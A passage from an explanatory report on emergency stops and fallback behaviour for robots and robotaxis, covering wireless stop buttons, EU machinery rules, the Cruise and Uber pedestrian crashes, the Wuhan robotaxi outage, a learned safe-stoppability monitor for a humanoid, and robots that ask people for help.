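| Position | The robot slid, or someone pushed it | Find the position again from a fresh scan, without relying on the old estimate |
| Load | A box fell off, or someone removed it | Weigh the load or look at it with a camera |
| Flags, such as "gripper closed" | The gripper opened when it lost power | Clear the flags and read the sensors again |
| Commands waiting to run | The path is no longer clear | Delete them and plan again |

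If a command from before an emergency stop is not cleared, the motors might carry it out as soon as they regain power, which could be as dangerous as Mars Polar Lander's uncleared touchdown flag. If the robot cannot confirm its position or its load, it should stay stopped even after a correct reset.

The position and load also depend on when the stop occurs. If an arm stops halfway through placing a box, the box is neither held securely nor fully placed. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends testing how industrial robots respond when someone withdraws their permission to act at random points during an action. The same test suits emergency stops, because pressing the button only while the robot is driving down an empty aisle will not show what happens to a half-placed box.

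### Stopping a robot by radio

A fixed machine can have a wire from every button to its relay. A mobile robot usually carries a button on its body, where people may not be able to reach it. At 2 m/s, the warehouse robot moves faster than most people walk, and anyone who catches up with it has to reach towards the machine that is endangering them. A person pinned against one side may not be able to reach a button on the other. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* advises making a stop available wherever someone might need it, but a robot that roams a building has too many such places to list easily.

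A person can instead carry a wireless button. Radio cannot directly reproduce the broken-wire principle, because a robot that receives no message can't tell whether the person wanted to stop it or the button's battery was flat. The button therefore usually sends a regular message, called a heartbeat, and the robot stops when the messages cease. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

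This rule makes the robot stop for every gap in reception. Suppose the transmitter sends a message every 50 ms, or 576,000 messages in an eight-hour shift, and the radio link loses 2 per cent of them at random.

| The robot stops after | Longest delay after a press | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 missed messages | 0.15 s | 4 or 5 per shift |
| 5 missed messages | 0.25 s | 1 in about 550 shifts |

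Waiting for two more messages nearly eliminates the unnecessary stops and adds only 0.2 m to the stopping distance at 2 m/s. In a real warehouse the benefit would be smaller, because messages tend to be lost in groups. If the robot drives behind a steel rack and loses contact for three seconds, it will stop under either setting. More antennas would help in that case, but a timeout long enough to prevent the stop would have to exceed three seconds, and the robot could travel 6 m in that time.

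Buttons on the walls are another option, and each needs a defined span of control, meaning the set of machines it stops. A button that stops every robot in the building is easy to understand and works even if a robot's position estimate is wrong, but it may halt fifty robots when only one needs to stop. A button that stops only nearby robots requires a way to determine which ones are nearby. If that depends on the robots' own position estimates, a robot with a wrong estimate could keep moving beside the person who pressed the button.

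### A stopping-time budget

The stopping distance is how far the robot moves between the first sign of danger and standstill. The table compares an arm moving at 250 mm/s with the warehouse robot at 2 m/s. IBF Solutions gives 250 mm/s as the upper limit for the reduced-speed function in ISO 10218-2:2025. The other figures are illustrative.

| Step | Arm: time | Arm: distance | Warehouse robot: time | Warehouse robot: distance |
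|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person notices the danger and presses the button | 1.0 s | 25 cm | 1.0 s | 200 cm |
| The radio signal times out | none | none | 0.15 s | 30 cm |
| The relay and drive respond | 0.05 s | 1 cm | 0.05 s | 10 cm |
| The robot brakes to a standstill | 0.2 s | 3 cm | 1.0 s | 100 cm |
| **Total** | **1.25 s** | **29 cm** | **2.2 s** | **340 cm** |

A real budget would use measured braking times. ISO 10218-1 has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Load, speed and floor surface affect both, so a figure for an empty robot on dry concrete is not enough.

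The person's reaction time accounts for 25 of the 29 cm the arm travels before it stops. Halving the relay's response time would save about half a centimetre, while halving the arm's speed would save more than 14 cm. The warehouse robot travels 2 m before anyone presses the button, and people can take much longer than one second to react. It therefore needs a scanner that triggers a protective stop automatically.

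### What European law will require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026), when it replaces a 2006 directive. In July 2026 the European Union amended it to require additional rules for high-risk AI systems to apply by 2 August 2028, but did not change the rules on stopping. The Regulation does not cover driverless cars that fall under European vehicle-approval law.

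Depending on the risk assessment, autonomous mobile machinery must operate inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. Its own control system must perform the safety functions, such as braking for a pedestrian, even when a remote supervisor gives orders.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a "supervisory function". This function must send a remote supervisor information about the machine's operation and position, and alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

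The Regulation permits these remote actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for a remote start, but it also covers remote stops. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose video has failed from stopping the robot through this function. Designers could avoid the problem by making the robot stop automatically when the video fails.

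The text defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch all the time, but it does not specify whether a lost network connection makes the function inactive. The rule about missing validation signals refers to remote-controlled machinery, and there is no equivalent for autonomous machines. Under a more general rule that applies to both, losing the connection must not create a hazard or prevent a stop that someone has already ordered.

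The Regulation's ordinary rules on normal and emergency stops, including latching, apply to mobile machinery's other functions, such as moving an arm, but not to travelling. For travelling, the machine must instead be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely under every load, speed, surface and slope that its manufacturer allows for. A manufacturer may still fit a latching button that stops the wheels, which would be the sensible choice for the warehouse robot.

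### Someone still has to notice

The first edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 1996) includes a diagram of the emergency stop sequence. The sequence begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, and all the steps in the circuit come after that.

Two early deaths involving industrial robots show how this step can fail. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams in a storage rack at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. Nobody found his body for half an hour. In 1981, a robotic arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan who had climbed over a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this and could not help him until someone managed to switch it off.

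Remote supervision can fail at the same point if the supervisor relies on the robot's internal state. If the delivery robot has slid into the road but its recorded position is still at the kerb, a supervisor who watches only a map drawn from that position will see the robot waiting safely and have no reason to press the button.

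## Robots for which stopping can be dangerous

If a supervisor notices that the delivery robot has slid into the road and presses the stop button, the robot will stay in the road. It still has to reach a minimal risk condition, where it is stable and the remaining risk is acceptable.

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car standing in the middle lane of a motorway is stable and stopped, but other traffic could still hit it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety document.

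### What happens when the motors lose power

| Robot | Without power | A possible minimal risk condition | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Brakes clamp the joints | Standing still | Working brakes |
| Car on a motorway | It rolls to a halt in its lane | Parked on the hard shoulder | A gap in the traffic, a correct position and a correct map |
| Drone | It falls | Landed on clear ground | Enough battery and a correct height |
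| Walking robot | It topples | Standing on both feet, or kneeling | Balance and room to move its limbs |

A robot arm can usually stop safely, but not if it has pinned someone against a table. If an autonomous car stops on a motorway, a driver who approaches at 130 km/h, reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 136 m to avoid hitting it. A drone that loses power at a height of 30 m hits the ground 2.5 s later at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. If a rigid robot 1.3 m tall topples like a pole, its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s.

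The car, the drone and the walking robot therefore can't rely on an emergency stop that only cuts the power. Each needs a fallback controller that keeps steering, flying or balancing it for several more seconds, using sensors, power and at least part of the robot's internal state.

### Choosing a fallback from the internal state

The best fallback also depends on where the robot is and what still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company, ranked its cars' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained and set a different response for each rank.

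| Degraded state | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, but the car needs maintenance | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Normal driving, with a tolerated fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with stricter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| 3 | Enough to reach the roadside | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Only the secondary driving system | Slow down gradually while steering clear of places such as junctions |
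| 5 | No primary automated driving | Stop quickly in the lane |

A scheme like this works only if the software picks the right row. Suppose the delivery robot's fallback is to stay put if it is on the pavement and to drive on to the far side if it is on a crossing. After its slide, the robot is in the road, but its recorded position is still on the pavement. If its battery now fails a check, the software selects "stay put" and reports a minimal risk condition.

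A robot can partly reduce the danger by using a fallback that does not depend on the part of its internal state that may be wrong. For example, if a drone's satellite receiver may be faulty, landing immediately is usually better than returning to the launch point, because returning requires a correct position and landing depends mainly on height. This does not apply when the drone is over a lake or a crowd.

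### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise's cars also had two broad responses to a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that in many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. The software chose between them based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with a Californian regulator. The table gives times from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

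| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m from the point of contact |
| −0.25 s | The car begins to send braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
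| 5.8 s | A mismatch between its wheel speeds puts it into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |

The car detected the collision. Its software then estimated where the impact was from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The pedestrian was so low and close to the bumper that the car's laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which ranked as less severe than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

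That choice depended on her position, and recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed it. For collisions, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the patchy classification as a contributing factor.

A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to find an acceptable place to stop. If the map had been correct, choosing the wrong fallback might have caused no further harm.

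The dragging ended because of a further software error. According to Luu's detailed notes on the investigation, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m), but it stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and the software misdiagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so a self-test of the components would have passed. But the car had data that contradicted its conclusion. Koopman notes that it had tracked the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, a few feet away, and then lost track of her. If a person disappears beside a car and the car registers an impact a moment later, the person may well be underneath. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before it moved again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024)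 repeats this advice. Operators had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, so the wait would have been about three seconds longer than the car's actual pause.

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, a car should pull over after a collision only when the chance that someone is under it is below about 1 in 1,000. After one brief, partial detection of a leg, the software cannot rule that out with enough confidence. Stopping in the lane is more dangerous on a fast road, where a stationary car might cause a second crash, but this was a city street with a limit of 25 mph.

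Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 systems and wrote an update that, it said, would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Luu's notes, the fleet had driven just over 5 million miles at the time. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, there would have been a 39 per cent chance of at least one such crash by then. At one in 100 million, the chance would have been 5 per cent. A single crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate in Cruise's range better.

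### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Robotaxis in Wuhan caused trouble by staying where they were, which is what the Cruise car should have done. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

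The police said that nobody was hurt. A commentary published 100 days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It attributes the outage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk response. The analysts in TechNode (2026) suspected that either a problem with cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms had activated a "safe stop" mechanism.

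Neither account is an official finding. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. In September, 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

If the lost-connection explanation is right, each car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping in the lane can be acceptable for one car because other traffic can usually get past it and a recovery crew can come straight away. Neither is true when a hundred cars stop together. If ten crews each take 20 minutes to reach and move a car, a single stranded car is gone in 20 minutes, but the last of a hundred is there for 200. Designers who assess the risk of a stop one car at a time will miss the effect of a single cause that stops many cars at once.

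San Francisco had a similar problem in December 2025, with a cause outside the cars. Fortune (2026) reports that a power cut knocked out traffic signals, and that robotaxis from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 then blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles.

A car that loses its connection normally still has working cameras, brakes and maps, so it could drive to the next lay-by or quiet side street and stop there, as a car in Cruise's third degraded state would. A robot that loses the signal from its wireless emergency stop button should instead stop immediately, because somebody may be trying to stop it. If the fault that cut the car's connection also damaged its software, a faulty controller might be driving it to the stopping place. The car would therefore need a separate check of its driving system before it drove on.

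### What regulators did, and what the rules require

China stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without a human ready to take over. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that local governments also had to strengthen their safety reviews, and that companies could not expand or begin new test projects. The freeze lasted until July, when *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that permits were available again. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) names Momenta as one company that then obtained a licence, for tests in Shenzhen. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, away from the busy centre.

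China also issued a mandatory safety standard for automated driving. According to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and lorries at automation levels 3 and 4. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, the draft completed in June has a clause directly relevant to Wuhan, which requires a vehicle to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. If the final text keeps that clause, manufacturers will have to show what their vehicles do without a network.

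The United Nations has had rules on minimal risk manoeuvres for longer. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. If the car asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it must begin the manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that limit from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 m.

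The regulation allows the car to stop in its own lane, and so treats a stop in live traffic as better than driving on with a failed system or an unresponsive driver. The gentle braking gives drivers behind more time to react. Later amendments also permit a lane change during the manoeuvre, which gives a capable car a chance to reach the hard shoulder. In mid-2026 the UN added its first global rules for driverless vehicles.

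### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

For a walking robot, the useful question comes before anyone presses the button: if the robot had to stop now, would it manage to? Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, express this as a probability. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, defines

V(x) = the probability that the fallback, started in state x, reaches a stable end state within a time limit, without harm on the way

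Harm means a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit. A state x counts as safe-stoppable if V(x), the probability that the fallback succeeds from x, is at least α, a threshold the engineer chooses. For example, a state from which the fallback succeeds 97 times out of 100 is safe-stoppable if α is 0.95 but not if it is 0.99.

V depends on both the robot's state and the fallback. For example, a robot leaning over a table may be able to freeze safely but unable to stand up straight without hitting a shelf, so it is safe-stoppable if the fallback is to freeze but not if it is to stand up. The definition also excludes states in which the robot is still upright but certain to fall.

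Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with dozens of joints whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor, and testing each state on real hardware would damage many robots. Sun and colleagues therefore developed PRISM, a method that trains a neural network to estimate V from simulated stops.

The researchers used a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, which had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. The fallback made the robot stand upright on both feet with its arms in a set position. To label a state, they copied it into a simulator, started the fallback there and recorded whether the robot reached the end position without falling or hitting anything. They simulated only one stop per state and gave each state a yes-or-no label. The network can still learn a probability from these labels, because if nine out of ten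 very similar states end well, the prediction that fits them best is 0.9.

Most moments in a task are easy to classify, so labelling them all wastes simulation time. PRISM concentrates on the difficult ones:

1. Record three runs of the task, label states at regular intervals and train a first monitor.
2. Test the monitor on a fixed set of labelled states and find where its errors are largest.
3. Record three more runs. Label many states in the regions where the monitor does badly and few elsewhere.
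4. Add the new labels to the old ones, train again and return to step 2.

### How well the monitor worked

The table compares PRISM with monitors trained on evenly spaced states. The last two columns give the share of each kind of state that the monitor classified correctly.

| Source of the states | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
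| Simulated robot | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated robot | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM recognised far more unsafe states than sampling evenly did with about the same number of labels. Part of that advantage may come from PRISM's more varied data, which covered 54 runs rather than 30. When both methods used 54 runs, sampling evenly did slightly better but needed 71 per cent more labels, so PRISM's clear benefit is that it reduces labelling.

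The real-robot results, from five runs held out of training, show a less clear improvement. PRISM recognised 0.8 percentage points more unsafe states than a monitor trained on states sampled evenly from the same 33 runs, but 7.3 points fewer safe ones. A stricter threshold on the other monitor might have produced much the same trade-off. Five runs of one task are also a small sample, because neighbouring states within a run resemble each other.

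The term "real robot" also needs qualifying, because the states came from the physical G1 but the stops that supplied the labels took place in the simulator. During recording, the researchers used an augmented-reality headset to project virtual surroundings around the robot, so that it could not hit real ones. The 94.1 per cent therefore measures agreement with simulated stops. Nobody has yet compared the monitor's predictions with a large number of real stops.

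Sun and colleagues also report that stops were usually unsafe because the arms or upper body hit something while the legs stayed still. The fallback had no information about the surroundings, so it moved the arms to their set position even when the robot was beside the cart. Stopping was most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and the danger was low while it walked. The monitor seems to have learned largely where in the room this fallback would hit the furniture. That is useful in a fixed workplace, but moving the cart would probably mean repeating the training. The results also provide less evidence about balance than one might expect from a study of a humanoid robot.

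#### What to do with the warning

About 35 per cent of states sampled evenly from real runs were unsafe to stop in. Out of 1,000 states sampled this way, a monitor with PRISM's accuracy would flag 329 of the 350 unsafe ones and miss 21. It would also flag 195 of the 650 safe ones, so it would raise an alarm in more than half of all states.

Under the paper's rule, the robot starts the fallback whenever the estimate of V drops below α. If α is 0.99 and the estimate drops to 0.98, this is reasonable because the stop will still almost certainly succeed. But if the estimate drops straight to 0.2, the robot starts a fallback that will probably fail. Runtime assurance monitors avoid this by predicting future states and switching while the fallback can still work.

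If a robot looks ahead and isn't allowed to enter any state from which it can't stop safely, it may never pick up the object. Sun and colleagues suggest improving the fallback, or adding a recovery step that first returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely. For an arm beside a cart, that step could mean withdrawing the hand along the path it came in by before standing up straight.

#### A floor with more grip

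The researchers then changed the simulated robot's physics without retraining the monitor. Altering the damping of the robot's joints or the strength of its motor control hardly affected the monitor's performance, but altering friction did.

| Simulated condition | States that were unsafe | Unsafe states recognised | Unsafe states missed per 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30.5% | 88.8% | 34 |
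| Lower friction | 30.7% | 86.5% | 41 |
| Higher friction | 36.8% | 74.7% | 93 |

An abrupt stop can be more dangerous on a floor with more grip. According to Sun and colleagues, a foot normally slides a little during such a stop, which uses up some of the robot's momentum. On a floor with more grip the foot holds, and the robot tips over the edge of the foot. The monitor had not learned about these falls, but it still recognised 91.5 per cent of safe states, compared with 91.9 per cent before, so an operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would not notice the problem. A robot that walks from polished concrete onto a rubber mat might need a different monitor, and it would first have to detect the change of floor.

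#### A threshold that runs backwards

In the published test, a higher α made the monitor less strict. This conflicts with the paper's formula, in which a higher α means that a state needs a higher chance of success to count as safe.

| α | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.49 | 78.56% | 98.44% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
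| 0.55 | 96.82% | 89.14% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

A likely reason is that the network in this test scored danger instead of safety. In the paper's plot of one run, positive scores do mean unsafe. If so, the trade-off is sound, but an engineer who followed the formula and raised α for extra caution would probably get a monitor that missed more dangers.

Moving the threshold α from 0.47 to 0.57 changes the share of unsafe states missed from 0.6 to 18 per cent, so many scores must lie near 0.5. The researchers describe their labels as nearly deterministic, meaning that a stop from a given state almost always ends the same way. A well-calibrated estimate of V should therefore be close to 0 or 1 for most states, and it would be unwise to read these scores as real probabilities of a successful stop.

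### Does 99 per cent satisfy a safety standard?

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states meets the requirements of Safety Integrity Level 2, the second of the four levels in IEC 61508. The standard has two numerical scales for this level, and the claim fits only one of them.

| How often the safety function has to act | Limit for level 2 |
|---|---|
| No more than once a year | Fails dangerously less than once in 100 demands |
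| More often, or continuously | Fails dangerously less than once in a million hours |

A miss rate of 0.62 per cent would pass on the first scale because it is below 1 in 100, but a monitor that judges a working robot's state from moment to moment belongs on the second. If it had to recognise an unsafe state only once an hour, it would miss 0.0062 of them per hour on average, about 6,000 times the limit on that scale. A miss would hurt someone only if the robot had to stop at that moment. But to meet the limit, no more than about one miss in 6,000 could be dangerous, and the paper gives no evidence for that.

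The limits also apply to the complete safety function, including the cameras, the computer and the fallback, and IEC 61508 has requirements for how engineers specify, design, test and change it. An accuracy score doesn't show that a system meets those limits or requirements. The 99.38 per cent figure comes from simulated stops, at a setting that rejects 38 per cent of safe states. The corresponding figure was 94.1 per cent for states from the real robot and, in a separate simulation, 74.7 per cent on a floor with more grip. PRISM is a promising way to find out where a fallback fails, and engineers could use it for that today without relying on it as a certified safeguard.

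### Standing, kneeling and the draft standard

Another drawback of the G1's end position is that a humanoid standing upright needs motor power to stay balanced. Power therefore has to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 does not allow for emergencies. A robot that first lowered itself onto its knees could rest there with its motors off, which would make the whole movement a category 1 stop.

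Agility Robotics, an American company that makes humanoids for warehouses, has a robot that kneels when a person approaches. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and leaves it less far to fall. Because kneeling takes time, the robot has to detect people before they get close. If it needs two seconds to kneel and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, its sensors have to detect that person while they are still at least 3.2 m outside its reach. Kneeling can also go wrong, for instance if the robot is on a step, is holding a heavy box, or has someone's foot beneath its knee.

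ISO is developing an international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft at stage 30.20, open for comment by ISO's national members, with further drafts and votes still to come.

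It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it doesn't cover humanoids in shops or homes, drones, or road vehicles. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for a particular job. For the G1, much of the danger came from the installation, namely the position of a cart relative to a moving arm.

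## Handing the decision to a person

When a robot's evidence isn't enough to determine whether it should keep driving or stop, many designs leave the decision to a person. That person may watch the robot all the time, answer when it asks for help, or stand nearby and press a stop button.

| Role | What the person has to know | Time to act | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | What is happening around the robot, and what it will do next | A few seconds at most | Attention drifts |
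| Answering when the robot asks | What the robot is unsure about, and what is really there | Seconds to minutes, if the robot can wait safely | The robot doesn't ask, or many robots ask at once |
| Pressing stop nearby | That someone is in danger, which button stops which robot, and whether stopping is safe | About a second | Nobody sees the danger or can reach the button |

Someone standing nearby can see the danger directly and doesn't need to understand the robot's software. They still need to know what a stop will do, because pressing the stop button on a humanoid mid-stride could make it fall on the person they are trying to protect. Continuous watching is the hardest of these jobs, because the watcher has to notice a fault without any prompt.

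### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software recorded.

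| Time before impact | Recorded as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately driving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
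| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors detected her throughout, and the system reported no faults. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not determine that she was crossing the road, so it treated her as standing still or moving along a lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

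The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent braking. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time it ended, braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, so the car did not brake hard to soften the impact and hit her at 63 km/h.

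The speeds in the report put the car about 22 m from her when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked at its limit straight away, and if the brakes had needed no time to build up force, it would have hit her at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 m/s, or about 29 km/h

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

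With Volvo's system off and its own braking delayed, Uber relied on the operator. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Six seconds before impact, she looked down again for five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after.

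The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### How long people take to notice and respond

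Psychologists knew long before driverless cars that people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report when it occasionally took a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

A person who gets an alert doesn't have to notice the problem unaided, but still needs time to respond. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when prompted. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they were busy with another task. None of the prompts was urgent, so people may respond faster in an emergency, but they would also have to work out what was wrong.

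Uber's operator had responded to an alert earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later. At 20 m/s, a three-second response followed by braking at 7 m/s² requires

20 × 3 + 20² / (2 × 7) = 60 + 29 = 89 m

The car covers 89 m in about 4.4 seconds, so an alert would have had to sound within 1.2 seconds of the first detection. At that point the software had recorded only an object outside the car's path. An alarm for every such object would sound so often that the operator would soon learn to ignore it.

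### How a robot decides to ask

A person doesn't have to constantly watch a robot that asks for help, but the robot has to detect when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with a large language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one.

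1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model assigns each option a confidence.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With invented confidences and a threshold of 0.20, the robot asks about the first instruction below and acts on the second.

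| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave the plastic bowl | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Microwave the metal bowl | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Not listed here | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **Options kept** | **2** | **1** |

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which the learned failure detectors also use to set their alarms. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example scenarios and score each one by subtracting the model's confidence in the correct option from 1. Suppose they want to be 99 per cent sure that a threshold set from these 400 examples will let the robot succeed in at least 85 per cent of new scenarios. They then use the 357th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.20. For a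 task with several steps, they calculate the score from the lowest confidence the model gave to any of the correct steps.

The model's confidences don't have to be accurate. If the model often assigns high confidence to wrong answers, the correct answers in the examples get low confidences, so the threshold drops and the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. A robot that always asked for help would also reach the target, so the method should be judged by how rarely it needs help. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

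The 85 per cent figure applies to the robot and the person together, and the proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. The figure also counts all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as leaving a bowl on the counter. Getting a robot to ask for help the right amount is still difficult. In the 2026 tests by Obi and colleagues, GPT-4o asked about too many safe commands, and SafeGate asked about too few ambiguous ones.

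KnowNo's guarantee also holds only if new scenarios resemble the examples. If something changes for every robot in a city at once, the success rate or the number of requests for help could move far from its usual level.

### The San Francisco power cut

Such a change happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's robotaxis blocking roads. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), the cut affected up to 130,000 customers, and videos showed several cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

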